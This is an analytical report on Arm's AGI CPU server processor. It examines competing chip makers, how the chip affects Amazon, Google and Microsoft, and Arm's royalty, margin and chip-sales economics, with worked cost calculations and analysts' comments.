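Of the companies here, Ampere Computing most closely resembles Arm's new business. It sells server processors with many low-power, single-threaded cores to cloud companies and server makers. Its earlier Altra chips used Arm's Neoverse cores, while its AmpereOne chips have up to 192 cores of Ampere's own design. A cloud company without its own processor could reasonably consider either AmpereOne or the AGI CPU for the same web servers, databases and agent sandboxes.

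Ampere's history is also a warning for Arm, because it shows that a merchant seller can help prove that Arm servers work and then lose its largest customers to their own designs. Microsoft and Google both rented out machines with Ampere's Altra processors, then introduced their own Arm chips. By 2024 Ampere's annual sales were only about $16 million.

SoftBank, which controls Arm, bought Ampere for $6.5 billion in 2025. Arm and Ampere therefore compete for customers while their profits go largely to the same owner, so SoftBank has little reason to let them undercut each other. It might give them different markets, combine their engineering or eventually drop one line of chips. Because the companies share an owner, Ampere's absence from Arm's list of launch supporters is weak evidence about relations between them.

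Oracle's choices are probably a better guide. It was one of Ampere's main investors and its best-known customer, but it sold its stake to SoftBank. It has since added Nvidia's Vera to its cloud and announced plans for the AGI CPU. Oracle can still offer Ampere's processors to existing users, but Ampere must now compete with its sister company Arm and with Nvidia for new orders.

### Qualcomm

Qualcomm is best known for phone processors and has tried servers before. It launched the 48-core Centriq in 2017 and abandoned it soon afterwards. In 2021 it bought Nuvia, a start-up that was designing an Arm server core, and the purchase led to a lawsuit from Arm. Qualcomm first used Nuvia's work in laptops.

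In May 2025 Qualcomm announced plans to return to server CPUs with processors that could connect to Nvidia's GPUs. It also signed a preliminary agreement with Humain, a Saudi AI company, to develop data-centre products. Later that year it announced two accelerators for running AI models, the AI200 and AI250, with Humain as the first customer.

If customers can order Qualcomm's CPU alone, Qualcomm will compete with Arm much as Nvidia does, using its own cores under a licence for Arm's instruction set. If the CPU comes mainly with Qualcomm's accelerators or in custom projects, fewer buyers will choose directly between it and the AGI CPU. Qualcomm was also missing from Arm's list of supporters, which is unsurprising given their legal dispute.

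### Fujitsu

Fujitsu designs Arm processors mainly for supercomputers. Its A64FX powers Fugaku, which was the world's fastest computer when it entered service in 2020. Its next design, Monaka, has 144 cores and is meant for data centres as well as supercomputers. Fujitsu plans to release it in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027.

Fujitsu's Monaka is very close to the AGI CPU in its specifications, with a similar number of cores and an emphasis on low power use and air cooling. It should reach customers not long after Arm's chip. Fujitsu's strongest market is likely to be Japan, where government bodies and large companies may value a processor designed in the country. Elsewhere, Arm has an advantage in the customers it has already named.

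Fujitsu wasn't among Arm's launch supporters either, yet it helped develop Arm's October test method. The method gives both companies a way to argue that x86 benchmarks undervalue their chips. Fujitsu has also agreed with Nvidia to connect Monaka to Nvidia's GPUs, so it is working with two companies whose processors will compete with its own.

### Broadcom and Marvell

Broadcom and Marvell mostly help other companies make their own chips. A client decides what the chip should do, and Broadcom or Marvell supplies some or all of the detailed design, high-speed connections and manufacturing arrangements. Their main clients are large cloud and AI companies. The finished chip belongs to one client, so another company can't order it in place of an AGI CPU.

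Broadcom and Marvell have both worked on merchant Arm server chips. Broadcom began a design called Vulcan but abandoned it, and Cavium took it over and sold it as ThunderX2. Marvell then bought Cavium. In 2020 Marvell cancelled the general-purpose version of the next chip, ThunderX3, to concentrate on custom designs for large customers. Like Ampere, it found that the biggest buyers of Arm servers wanted their own processors.

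Arm now competes with these sellers at an earlier stage, when a company decides whether to design a chip. A buyer that would have paid Marvell for a custom server CPU might find the AGI CPU good enough and save several years of work. This is more likely for a medium-sized cloud company than for Google, which can spread the cost of a design over far more servers.

Their launch statements also describe the AGI CPU as a product for other buyers. Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas expects it to open Arm technology to "a broad range of customers", and Marvell's Matt Murphy writes of "a new set of customers". Broadcom could even gain from the chip. Broadcom helps Meta and OpenAI, both AGI CPU customers, develop their accelerators, which need CPUs beside them.

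Arm's design work could create a sharper conflict. To bring more of the AGI CPU's design in-house, Arm needs engineers with much the same skills as those at Broadcom and Marvell. If it later offers those engineers' services to clients that want a modified AGI CPU, it will compete with Broadcom and Marvell for the same contracts.

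## What does the AGI CPU mean for Amazon, Google and Microsoft?

The AGI CPU has probably taken little business from Amazon, Google and Microsoft so far. They design their own Arm server chips and rent them out as cloud computing, so Arm's chip competes with theirs only indirectly. Other cloud companies can buy it to offer Arm machines, and large customers can buy it to move work out of the cloud. The three companies could also buy it instead of designing their next chip. There is no public evidence that any of them has lost a major customer or cancelled a design because of it.

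### Competing with a chip that is not for sale

Amazon's customers rent Graviton processors by the hour as part of a virtual machine, which is a share of a server's cores, memory and network connection. They can't buy the chip itself. They compare the total cost of getting a job done, and the price of the chip is a small part of that.

Suppose a 136-core chip costs $5,000 and runs for five years, or 43,800 hours. The chip then costs 11 cents an hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per core. If the cloud company charges 4 cents an hour per core, the chip accounts for about 2% of the bill. The rest pays for memory, buildings, electricity, staff, idle machines and profit.

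A cheaper chip would therefore make little difference to the customer, although the cloud company would save money on every chip it installs. Speed matters more to the customer, who can rent 17% fewer cores if each one does 20% more work.

### Graviton, Axion and Cobalt in December 2026

| | Amazon Graviton5 | Google Axion | Microsoft Cobalt 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm core | Neoverse V3 | Neoverse N3 in the newest version, V2 in the first | Neoverse V3 |
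| Cores per chip | 192 | Not disclosed | 132 |
| Announced | December 2025 | April 2024 (first version) | November 2025 |
| Open to all customers | June 2026 | April 2026 (N3 version) | November 2026 |
| Licence | Core licence, apparently | Core licence, apparently | Compute subsystem |

The contracts are private, but the choice of core is a good indication of each company's licence. TechInsights' *Arm Neoverse V3 Heads to the Clouds in AWS Graviton5* (2026) describes Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 as custom processors based on Arm's own reference cores. Google Cloud says its latest Axion is also based on an Arm core, the N3. Nvidia, by contrast, designed the core for Vera from scratch.

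Of the three companies, Amazon uses its own chip, Graviton, on the largest scale. Converge Digest's *AWS Debuts Graviton5* reported that Graviton had made up more than half of the CPU capacity added to Amazon's cloud for three years in a row. More than 120,000 customers build on it, according to Amazon (2025). In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that two large customers had asked to buy all of the year's Graviton capacity. Amazon refused because other customers needed it too.

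Microsoft started later. Its first Cobalt chip has been available since 2024 and was in 32 of its cloud regions (groups of data centres) when ITdaily published *Microsoft Unveils Cobalt 200*. Its successor, Cobalt 200, was in 14 regions by 18 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Arm-Based Cobalt 200 Virtual Machines Reach 14 Regions* (2026). Microsoft also runs parts of Teams, Microsoft 365 and its own database services on Cobalt, according to an Arm post for developers.

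Google has published the least about its chip, Axion. TechRadar noted in 2024 that Google would not give the number of cores. Google uses Axion internally as the host processor for the eighth generation of TPUs, its AI accelerators, according to *Arm Axion Heads Google’s 8th-Gen TPUs as Cloud Pivots to Agentic AI* (James, 2026). Google can therefore keep using Axion even if outside customers prefer another company's Arm machines.

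### Rival clouds can now buy an Arm chip

Jassy wrote in his letter that Graviton has up to 40% better price-performance than x86, meaning the amount of work a customer gets for each dollar. Until recently, a smaller cloud company that wanted to match this with Arm servers had few options besides Ampere's processors. It can now order the AGI CPU or Nvidia's Vera. Oracle, Verda and ByteDance's cloud division all plan to offer the AGI CPU.

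Smaller clouds that buy the AGI CPU will pay more for each processor than Amazon does, because Arm has to make a profit on the chip. With a gross margin of 40%, Arm would keep $2,000 of a $5,000 price. Spread over five years, that is about 0.03 cents per core-hour, too little to stop a smaller cloud from competing with Amazon on price.

The data that customers already keep in its cloud gives Amazon stronger protection. Jassy argues that companies want to run AI close to their existing applications and databases, and that more of these are in Amazon's cloud than anywhere else. Customers have good reason to run an agent in the same building as a database it queries hundreds of times, so a cheaper Arm machine at Oracle is of limited use to them if the database stays with Amazon.

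The spread of Arm servers, however, makes it easier for customers to leave Amazon, so they can bargain harder with it. It also makes converting software to Arm less of a commitment, which may persuade more x86 customers to try Arm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would gain some of those customers.

Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46.0 billion, according to its October results (Amazon, 2026). While sales are growing this fast, any business Amazon loses to rivals using the AGI CPU would be hard to see. Oracle, for example, could win a great deal of work with the chip without leaving any of Amazon's servers idle.

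### Moving work out of the cloud

A large customer can also buy AGI CPUs and run them in its own data centres. Meta is the obvious candidate because it helped design the chip, but in April 2026, a month after the launch, it signed up for tens of millions of Amazon's Graviton cores.

Meta is renting those cores rather than buying chips. SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026) describes the deal as several years of access to Graviton for running AI agents. Twenty million cores would take about 104,000 Graviton5 processors, at 192 cores each, or about 147,000 AGI CPUs.

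Meta helped design the AGI CPU but still agreed to rent Graviton processors from Amazon. In Amazon's announcement of the deal, Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, called diversifying Meta's sources of computing "a strategic imperative". He had praised the AGI CPU a month earlier. The deal doesn't show that Meta prefers Graviton, because Meta needed processors in 2026 and Arm could not yet deliver in quantity.

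Two other AGI CPU customers have close ties to Amazon. OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to Jassy's letter, and signed a further agreement in the autumn. SAP has worked with Amazon since 2023 to run its HANA Cloud database on Graviton. SAP measured gains of 35% to 60% in transaction queries on Graviton5, so it has little technical reason to move the database off Graviton. It could use the AGI CPU for other work, or for customers that want SAP's software outside a public cloud.

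Amazon's accounts give a rough idea of what a customer could save by leaving its cloud. The cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, or 39 cents per dollar. A customer that could run servers as cheaply as Amazon would pay about 61 cents for what it now rents for a dollar.

But the owner of a server pays for it even when it is idle, while a renter can stop paying when the work is done. If owning costs 61 cents for every dollar of rent, it is cheaper only when the server is needed more than 61% of the time. The threshold is probably different for a company as large as Meta, because big customers negotiate discounts and the profit figure covers all of Amazon's cloud services.

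Steady work, such as running a social network, is therefore a better candidate for AGI CPUs than agent work that comes in bursts. A customer could buy enough processors for its normal load and rent Graviton at busy times. Amazon would then lose the most predictable part of its business with that customer.

### What it costs to design a server CPU

Developing a server CPU in-house takes about 1,000 engineers and $500 million, according to one industry estimate. The dollar figure may be low. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year, $500 million covers two years of their time and leaves nothing for design software, test chips or the masks for printing circuits.

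The company recovers this money through a lower cost per chip, because it no longer pays another chip seller's profit, though it does pay Arm for the technology. The next table shows how many chips it would have to install to recover $500 million. The last column compares that number with about 32.5 million server CPUs a year, which is four times Jon Peddie Research's figure for the third quarter of 2026.

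| Assumed saving per chip | Chips needed to break even | Share of a year's world shipments |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000,000 | 3.1% |
| $1,000 | 500,000 | 1.5% |
| $2,000 | 250,000 | 0.8% |

A company can spread these purchases over the life of the design, but that life is short. Microsoft announced its first two Cobalt chips two years apart. If each chip saved $1,000, Microsoft would need to install 250,000 a year to recover the cost of each generation before the next one arrives.

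Amazon can reach such numbers. The 104,000 processors in the Meta calculation would take it about a fifth of the way to 500,000. Google and Microsoft probably can too, and so could Meta and the largest Chinese internet companies. A smaller cloud company that needs 20,000 chips would have to spread $500 million over them, or $25,000 each, several times what the processor itself might cost. Arm's chip gives such a company an option it could not afford before.

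The AGI CPU also makes designing a chip less worthwhile for companies that can afford to design one. Suppose an in-house chip saves $2,000 compared with an x86 processor, and the design pays for itself after 250,000 chips. If the AGI CPU does the same work for $1,000 less than the x86 processor, the in-house chip saves only $1,000 compared with the AGI CPU, and the company needs 500,000 chips to recover the design cost. The effect should be strongest on companies that have not yet hired a design team. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have engineers and working designs, although they still pay for each new generation.

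The $500 million estimate also fits some designs better than others. Microsoft bought Arm's compute subsystem to speed up the design of Cobalt 200, according to heise's *Azure Cobalt 200*. That should reduce its costs, but Microsoft still evaluated more than 350,000 possible configurations before settling on one.

### Would they buy the AGI CPU instead?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already buy processors from Intel and AMD, partly because many customers need x86 machines. Arm's chip can't meet that need, and it runs much the same software as the companies' own Graviton, Axion and Cobalt chips, so they would need it to be cheaper, faster or easier to get than those.

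Of the three, Microsoft has the chip most like Arm's, so it would give up the least performance by buying Arm's instead. But it would lose the features it added, which include per-core power control and on-chip accelerators, according to All About Circuits. Such accelerators can take over routine jobs, which leaves more core time for customers.

Microsoft shows no sign of giving up its own server processors. EconoTimes says the company is preparing to deploy more of them. Bilgin and Goldenberg (2026) promote Cobalt 200 machines for chip-design software in *Designing Azure silicon on Azure silicon*, whose title refers to Microsoft's own chips.

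Google has a clearer gap in its range. Its Axion chips use either the older V2 core or the N3, which Arm designed more for efficiency than for per-core speed. Google appears to have no chip with the V3, so buying the AGI CPU could give it faster Arm machines while it works on a successor. This would make sense technically, but Google hasn't announced a purchase.

Of the three companies, Amazon has the least to gain from the AGI CPU. Its own Graviton5 has 56 more cores, and Amazon is still extending the chip's use. On 1 December it announced Graviton5 machines with up to 3 terabytes of memory and others with 600 gigabits a second of networking (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon designs the chip and the server together, so it can use cooling methods that suit its own buildings.

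Amazon could still fit the AGI CPU into its cloud without much trouble, because all of its cloud machines use Nitro, separate Amazon-designed hardware that handles networking and security whichever processor the machine has. During a shortage, Amazon might take any good processor it could get. But TSMC makes both Amazon's Graviton5 and the AGI CPU with 3-nanometre technology, so buying Arm's chip would help only if Arm had production capacity that Amazon could not obtain directly.

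A cloud company could also use the AGI CPU as a bargaining tool without buying many. When Microsoft negotiates a new licence, for example, it could compare the price of Arm's finished chip with the full cost of its next Cobalt. Arm could use the same comparison, because it will have a better idea of what a complete server chip costs to develop.

### Who gets new Arm cores first?

Licensees have reason to worry that Arm will keep its newest cores for its own chips. For the V3, the dates show the opposite.

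| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Arm announces the V3 and N3 designs |
| November 2025 | Microsoft announces Cobalt 200 |
| December 2025 | Amazon announces Graviton5 |
| March 2026 | Arm announces the AGI CPU |
| June 2026 | All Amazon customers can rent Graviton5 |
| November 2026 | All Microsoft customers can rent Cobalt 200 |
| January to March 2027 | Arm expects its first commercial deliveries |

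When Microsoft unveiled Cobalt 200, Arm called it the first publicly announced chip to use the V3 subsystem. Arm announced its own chip four months later. If Arm meets its latest forecast, AGI CPU deliveries will begin seven to nine months after customers could first rent Graviton5, and two to four months after they could first rent Cobalt 200.

These dates show when finished chips appeared, not when each design team received the core. Arm and Meta began work on the AGI CPU in 2023, before Arm publicly announced the V3. Amazon and Microsoft probably had early access too, but outsiders can't compare when each team got it. Arm may also have finished last because it was inexperienced, as this was its first production chip. The V3 record is good evidence that Arm did not hold back its licensees' chips to let its own go first, but it is weaker evidence of what Arm will do with a second generation,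 when it will have a trained team and customers waiting.

In September 2026 Arm released another design to licensees, the Neoverse CSS N4, while its own chip still used the V3. According to Patrizio, the N4 allows up to 128 cores on one piece of silicon and supports LPDDR6 memory and PCIe 7. Both are a generation newer than what the AGI CPU supports.

Arm says the N4 subsystem delivers up to twice the performance of the N3 version and 1.25 times the performance per watt. If both figures describe the same configuration, the new design uses 1.6 times the power. Memory bandwidth rises by a factor of 1.75, slightly less than performance, so programs limited by memory bandwidth may not double in speed.

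Google is a natural candidate for the N4, since its latest Axion uses the N3. (Google calls the machines with that chip "N4A", but the name is unrelated to Arm's N4 core.) Microsoft could also return to the N series, which it used for the first Cobalt.

The September release supports Awad's promise that licensees and Arm's own chips would move forward together. But licensees still need time to turn a design into a chip. Microsoft announced its V3 chip 21 months after Arm announced the V3 subsystem. A licensee that took as long with the N4 would announce a chip in June 2028. Arm's second AGI CPU could be out by then, though Arm has not said which core it will use.

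If Arm sells a chip with the V3's successor while Amazon and Microsoft are still waiting for a finished design, they will have good reason to think Arm favours its own product. If all three receive the design at the same time and Arm works faster, Amazon and Microsoft may be unhappy, but they will have less reason to complain.

### What the three companies said and did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all gave friendly statements for Arm's launch announcement, but only Google and Microsoft mentioned the new chip. Google's Amin Vahdat praised Axion, then wrote that the new chip could open up new computing capabilities "across the industry". Microsoft's Rani Borkar welcomed "Arm’s AGI CPU and ongoing CSS investments". Microsoft builds Cobalt from Arm's compute subsystems (CSS), so it has an interest in Arm continuing to invest in them.

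None of the three companies said it would buy the chip. Amazon's James Hamilton wrote only about Graviton and the long partnership with Arm. That may have been a polite way to avoid endorsing a competitor, or it may reflect what he has worked on, as he has written about Arm servers since 2009.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem to be acting much as they did before March. Amazon and Microsoft have made their V3 chips generally available, and Google is using Axion for more work. Arm still promotes their products, and its September announcement mentioned agent sandboxes running on Axion and Cobalt 200. Arm also appears to use Graviton. In Amazon's Graviton5 announcement, an executive from the design-software company Synopsys says Arm has seen chip simulations run up to 40% faster on the new processor.

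### Amazon may sell chips too

On 29 October 2026, Jassy told investors that Amazon would start selling Trainium, its AI accelerator, to other companies in late 2027, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*. Amazon has announced no plan to sell Graviton.

Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon has a strong case for selling its own chips, including Graviton, because other chip sellers charge such large markups. Graviton has the same core design as the AGI CPU and more cores, so Arm would compete directly with Amazon, its own licensee, for the same orders, much as it already does with Nvidia. Amazon's licence terms are private, so it is unclear whether they would allow these sales without a new agreement.

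Jassy's main argument against selling is that Amazon can earn more from a chip by renting it out for five or six years, although selling it brings in money sooner. Production is also limited, because advanced chip companies rely on the same manufacturer and "everybody gets an allocation". Amazon already has more demand for Graviton machines than it can meet, so it has little reason to sell the processors until supply improves.

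## How does Arm earn money from its rivals, and what does selling chips change?

Arm expects to earn about ten times as much from a processor it sells itself as from one a licensee sells. At the March launch, Child, the chief financial officer, gave investors the example of a $1,000 chip, which brings Arm about $50 if a licensee builds it around an Arm core and about $500, before development costs, if Arm sells it. Arm can therefore take a sale from Nvidia and earn more than the royalty it loses. The larger risks are that the chip business fails to cover its own costs, or that it drives away a licensee whose payments Arm needs.

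### What licensees pay now

Arm's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026 was $1.443 billion, 27% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. Arm had not yet begun delivering chips commercially, so almost all of this came from licences, royalties and related services. The next table adds figures for the March quarter from Converge Digest and for the June quarter from Arm's July call.

| Quarter ending | Licences and other | Royalties | Total |
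|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $819 million | $671 million | $1.49 billion |
| June 2026 | $574 million | $715 million | $1.29 billion |
| September 2026 | $773 million | $670 million | $1.44 billion |

Licences brought in about $260 million of the $310 million increase over the year. *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) makes the same point, drawing on Arm's shareholder letter of 4 November. Licence income is uneven because a few large contracts can fall in one quarter. Arm prefers investors to watch the annualized value of its contracts, which rose only 12%, to $1.79 billion.

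Arm's agreement to provide technology and design services to SoftBank, its controlling shareholder, contributed $193 million in the June quarter, a third of all licence income. Arm expected the agreement to bring in about $200 million a quarter for the rest of the year.

Royalties grew by 8%. Licensees reported shipping more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in a quarter for the first time, according to 金融界's *Arm第二财季营收14.4亿美元，同比增27%创第二财季营收纪录* (2026). The $670 million in royalties averaged less than 7 cents a chip because most of those chips are small and cheap. Arm would collect about $200 on a $4,000 server processor, as much as it collects on about 3,000 average chips.

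Data-centre royalties doubled over the year, while high memory prices hurt phone sales. Arm's total royalties were about $620 million a year earlier, so the growth rates allow a rough estimate of the data-centre amount. It rose from about $50 million to $100 million if all other royalties stayed the same, or from about $100 million to $200 million if they fell by a tenth. Some data-centre royalties come from networking chips, not CPUs.

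Royalties from Nvidia could soon add much more. Nvidia's licence terms are private, but if it paid a 2% royalty on the $20 billion it expects from standalone Vera sales this year, Arm would receive $400 million. To make the same gross profit from the AGI CPU at a 40% margin, Arm would have to sell $1 billion of the chips. Arm therefore has a large financial interest in the success of its closest competitor.

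Arm can also collect more from each licensee. Child told investors that the number of Arm cores in a data-centre chip was rising by about 20% a year, which would mean 2.5 times as many after five years. More cores usually mean a higher price and so a higher royalty. Arm also plans to charge a higher rate for each new generation of its technology. Child expected royalties to grow by an average of 20% a year over five years. In the first half of this fiscal year they grew by about 15%.

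### Gross margin and research spending

Arm had revenue of $1.443 billion in the September quarter and direct costs of about $42 million, for a gross margin of 97.1% under standard accounting rules. The margin is this high because supplying another copy of a finished design costs almost nothing.

Creating the designs is expensive. Arm spent $857 million, or 59% of its revenue, on research and development in the quarter. Its operating profit was $201 million, and its net profit fell by 45% to $130 million.

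Arm also publishes adjusted figures that leave out some costs, mainly the shares it pays to staff. On that basis, research spending was $547 million, up 17%, and operating profit was $638 million. Arm's long-term profit targets also use adjusted figures, so they are higher than they would be under standard accounting.

Child said in March that Arm had already hired many of the engineers its chip plan needed. Since Arm had no significant chip revenue, it paid those engineers largely with money from its licensees. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have in effect helped finance a chip that may compete with theirs. The same research budget pays for the cores that Amazon and Microsoft license, so they benefit from it too.

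### The targets for chip sales

At the launch, Child cited "line of sight to more than $1 billion in chip demand" over two years, most of it in fiscal year 2028, which ends in March 2028. By May, Arm reported demand of more than $2 billion over fiscal years 2027 and 2028, but in July it had secured manufacturing capacity for only the first $1 billion. Demand can exceed what Arm can supply, although Wccftech treated the increase as a jump in revenue.

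In November, Arm said it had become more confident of reaching up to $2 billion in chip sales over the two years combined. It will report chip sales as a separate line once they reach 10% of its revenue, which Child expects in fiscal year 2028.

Child put the long-term target at "around $15 billion in FYE31", the fiscal year ending on 31 March 2031. Most of those sales would fall in calendar 2030. If nearly all of the $2 billion arrives in fiscal year 2028, Arm's chip sales would have to almost double in each of the next three years to reach that target.

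At an assumed price of $5,000 per chip, $2 billion in sales would be 400,000 chips. Sales of $15 billion would be 3 million chips, or about 9% of the server CPUs the world now buys in a year. Child expects Arm's average price to rise significantly by then, in which case Arm would need to sell fewer.

Child also gave revenue and margins for each part of the company in that year. The dollar profits and combined margins in this table are calculated from his figures.

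| Fiscal year 2031 targets | Licences and royalties | Chips | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Gross margin | 99% | At least 50% | About 70% |
| Gross profit | $9.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | Over 65% | Over 30% | About 44% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.0 billion |

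Chips would bring in 60% of Arm's revenue but only 41% of its operating profit. Arm's gross margin would fall from about 98% to 70%, yet its adjusted operating margin would be 44%, the same as in the September quarter. That requires operating expenses to grow much more slowly than revenue. The table implies that they would double from the present annual rate to about $6.4 billion, while revenue would more than quadruple.

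Arm also has to raise its chip margin from about 40% on the first generation to 50%, which it thinks will take a couple of years.

### How many licensees' chips can Arm afford to displace?

Arm would lose money by competing with its licensees if the royalties it lost exceeded its gross profit from selling chips. Suppose Arm sells a chip at price P with a gross margin of m, so its gross profit is mP. Each sale displaces, on average, d chips that licensees would otherwise have made. Arm would have earned a royalty at rate r on the value V of each of those chips, so it loses d × rV per sale.

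Arm is worse off only if the lost royalties exceed the gross profit, which happens when

d > mP ÷ rV

With equal chip prices, a 50% margin and a 5% royalty rate, the right-hand side is 10, so each chip Arm sells would have to displace more than ten of its licensees' chips before Arm lost money. At the first generation's 40% margin, the threshold is eight.

The threshold also depends on what the licensee buys from Arm. Arm has given the rates below for cores and subsystems, but the 2% for an architecture licence is an assumption. All the thresholds assume that the two chips have the same price.

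| What the licensee uses | Royalty rate | Threshold at a 40% margin | Threshold at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture licence | 2% | 20 chips | 25 chips |
| Armv9 core | 5% | 8 chips | 10 chips |
| Compute subsystem | 10% | 4 chips | 5 chips |

The real value of d is probably below one. Some AGI CPU buyers would otherwise have bought x86 processors, which pay Arm no royalty, and others might have had to wait for supply. For a worked example, take these assumptions:

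- Arm's chip and the licensee's chip both cost $5,000.
- Arm's gross margin is 40%.
- The licensee pays a 5% royalty.
- Four out of ten AGI CPUs displace one licensee chip each, so d is 0.4.

Arm earns a gross profit of $2,000 on each AGI CPU and loses an average of $100 in royalties, which leaves $1,900. If every AGI CPU displaced one licensee chip, Arm would still keep $1,750 on each.

An AGI CPU also has about one and a half times as many cores as a Vera, so d could be above one for a customer choosing between them. But at a 5% royalty, Arm would lose money on the exchange only if each Vera cost more than five times as much as an AGI CPU.

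Sometimes the customer for Arm's chip is also a licensee. For example, if Microsoft bought an AGI CPU instead of making another Cobalt, Arm would gain $2,000 and lose up to $500 at the subsystem rate. Child said some customers might eventually switch, and that Arm would profit if they did. Microsoft would have little reason to complain, because it would have chosen to switch.

If Oracle buys an AGI CPU instead of Nvidia's Vera and both cost $5,000, Nvidia loses the entire sale, while Arm loses at most $250 in royalties, assuming a rate of 5% or lower. The calculation therefore measures Arm's loss but is almost no guide to how much a licensee will mind. The same gap in profit could tempt Arm to make its licences less attractive, and competition authorities have taken up this concern.

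### Development costs and unsold chips

Arm has to pay for each chip design out of its gross profit. It has not published the AGI CPU's full development cost, so this example uses the industry estimate of $500 million for a server CPU. At a gross profit of $1,900 per chip, Arm would need to sell about 263,000 chips, for $1.3 billion in revenue, to recover that amount. If every chip displaced one that used an Arm subsystem, Arm would keep $1,500 per chip and need to sell about 333,000, for about $1.7 billion.

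On these assumptions, Arm would recover the cost with $2 billion of sales but not with $1 billion. The actual cost may have been lower, because Arm started from a subsystem it already had. But customers will expect new chips every year or two, and each design will need its own budget.

Arm also has to pay for chips before it knows whether it can sell them all. Processors that would sell for $2 billion at a 40% gross margin cost $1.2 billion to make. If Arm sold every chip, its gross profit would be $800 million. If a fifth of them went unsold and became worthless, sales would fall to $1.6 billion while the cost stayed at $1.2 billion, and gross profit would halve to $400 million.

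The risk of unsold stock is low during a shortage, when buyers take whatever they can get. It will be higher after 2027 if Arm has committed to much larger orders and factories have expanded. Child said in July that supply would loosen in 2028 and 2029, with estimates of the increase in wafer capacity ranging from 70% to 100% and an even larger increase in memory. Arm needs that capacity to reach its target, but its competitors will also have more chips to sell.

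Rising component prices are a more immediate problem. If the cost of each chip rose by 10% and Arm kept its price the same, the gross margin would fall from 40% to 34%.

Arm can afford the first generation. It had $3.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, three times the $1.2 billion in the example. If Arm reached its fiscal year 2031 target, however, production would cost up to $7.5 billion a year, and Arm would need much more cash or customers who pay in advance.

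### The cost of losing a licensee

The calculation so far assumes that a licensee loses some sales but remains an Arm customer. If the licensee moves its server chips to another architecture, Arm loses all future payments for them, including those for chips that never competed with the AGI CPU.

Suppose a large licensee makes 500,000 server processors a year, each worth $5,000, and pays a 5% royalty, or $125 million a year. With an assumed $50 million in annual licence fees, it pays Arm $175 million a year. Ten years of those payments, discounted at 10% a year because later money is worth less, are worth about $1.1 billion today.

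To replace that amount at a profit of $2,000 per chip, Arm would have to sell about 540,000 more AGI CPUs, for $2.7 billion. That is more than it hopes to sell in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 together. Each lost dollar of licence income is nearly a dollar of lost profit, because the income has almost no direct cost. To make up that dollar, Arm has to sell $2.50 worth of chips at a 40% margin, or $2 at 50%.

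Even a moderate risk of losing such a licensee could outweigh the first generation's profit. With $2 billion of sales and $500 million in development costs, Arm would have $300 million left before subtracting any displaced royalties. If the AGI CPU raised the chance of losing that licensee by 28 percentage points, the expected loss would also be about $300 million.

If Arm reached its later targets, its chip business would earn $4.5 billion in operating profit, which could make up for the loss of several such licensees. But those targets are still a few years away, and even in fiscal year 2031 Arm expects licences and royalties to earn more profit than chips.

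Contracts protect Arm for part of that time. Child said contracts already set the rates for 85% of the data-centre and other cloud royalties that Arm expected over five years. For all royalties, the share was about 70%, falling to 60% by fiscal year 2031. Even at a fixed rate, Arm's royalty income depends on how many chips each licensee decides to make.

### What managers, analysts and investors think

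Child's case for selling chips rests on market size as well as profit per chip. He put the data-centre CPU market at $24 billion when he spoke. Even if every processor in that market used an Arm subsystem at a 10% royalty, Arm would receive only $2.4 billion. By selling chips, it can compete for the full $24 billion, including orders from companies that cannot or do not want to design their own.

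Child expected the market to exceed $100 billion by fiscal year 2031, so Arm's $15 billion target would be a share of no more than 15%. In July, Haas said this forecast might prove conservative. Tom O'Malley of Barclays noted on the same call that AMD had just forecast $220 billion by the end of the decade. Arm would need about 7% of that to reach its target. Arm and AMD both sell server processors, so they have an interest in high forecasts, but the current shortage makes rapid growth easier to believe.

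Insider Monkey's *Arm Holdings (ARM)*, which covers an investor letter from the fund manager American Century Investments, links an upbeat outlook for Arm to AI infrastructure and demand for CPUs. Both would help Arm even if it sold only licences, so they don't settle whether it should sell chips.

Several analysts on the July call had doubts about supply. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Arm could not obtain another $1 billion worth of chips in a market he put at $50 billion. Haas replied that some companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply. Timm Schulze-Melander of Rothschild & Co Redburn asked whether one missing component could hold up an otherwise complete order, and Haas said he did not expect that. Futurum's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026) still named supply and execution as the limits on the chip business.

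Arya also asked whether Arm could go far with only a CPU, when Nvidia, Amazon and Google design their CPUs and accelerators to work together. This is a more lasting objection than the shortage. Haas pointed to the link that Nvidia licenses to other chip designers, but had nothing to announce. For now, Arm can compete only where customers choose the CPU separately. That part of the market may well be large enough for $15 billion in sales, but it is smaller than the whole market Child based his case on.

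The lower margins on chips have caused less argument. Joe Quatrochi of Wells Fargo asked whether chips beyond the first $1 billion would be less profitable, and Arm left its forecast unchanged. Child accepts that chips have far lower margins than licences but argues that total profit matters more than margin. He is right as long as Arm sells enough chips to pay for developing them.

Investors were more concerned about royalties in November. Arm reported royalty revenue of $670 million, below the $721 million analysts had expected, according to 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*. Arm's shares fell by about 3.5% in after-hours trading, although total revenue and adjusted profit had beaten forecasts.

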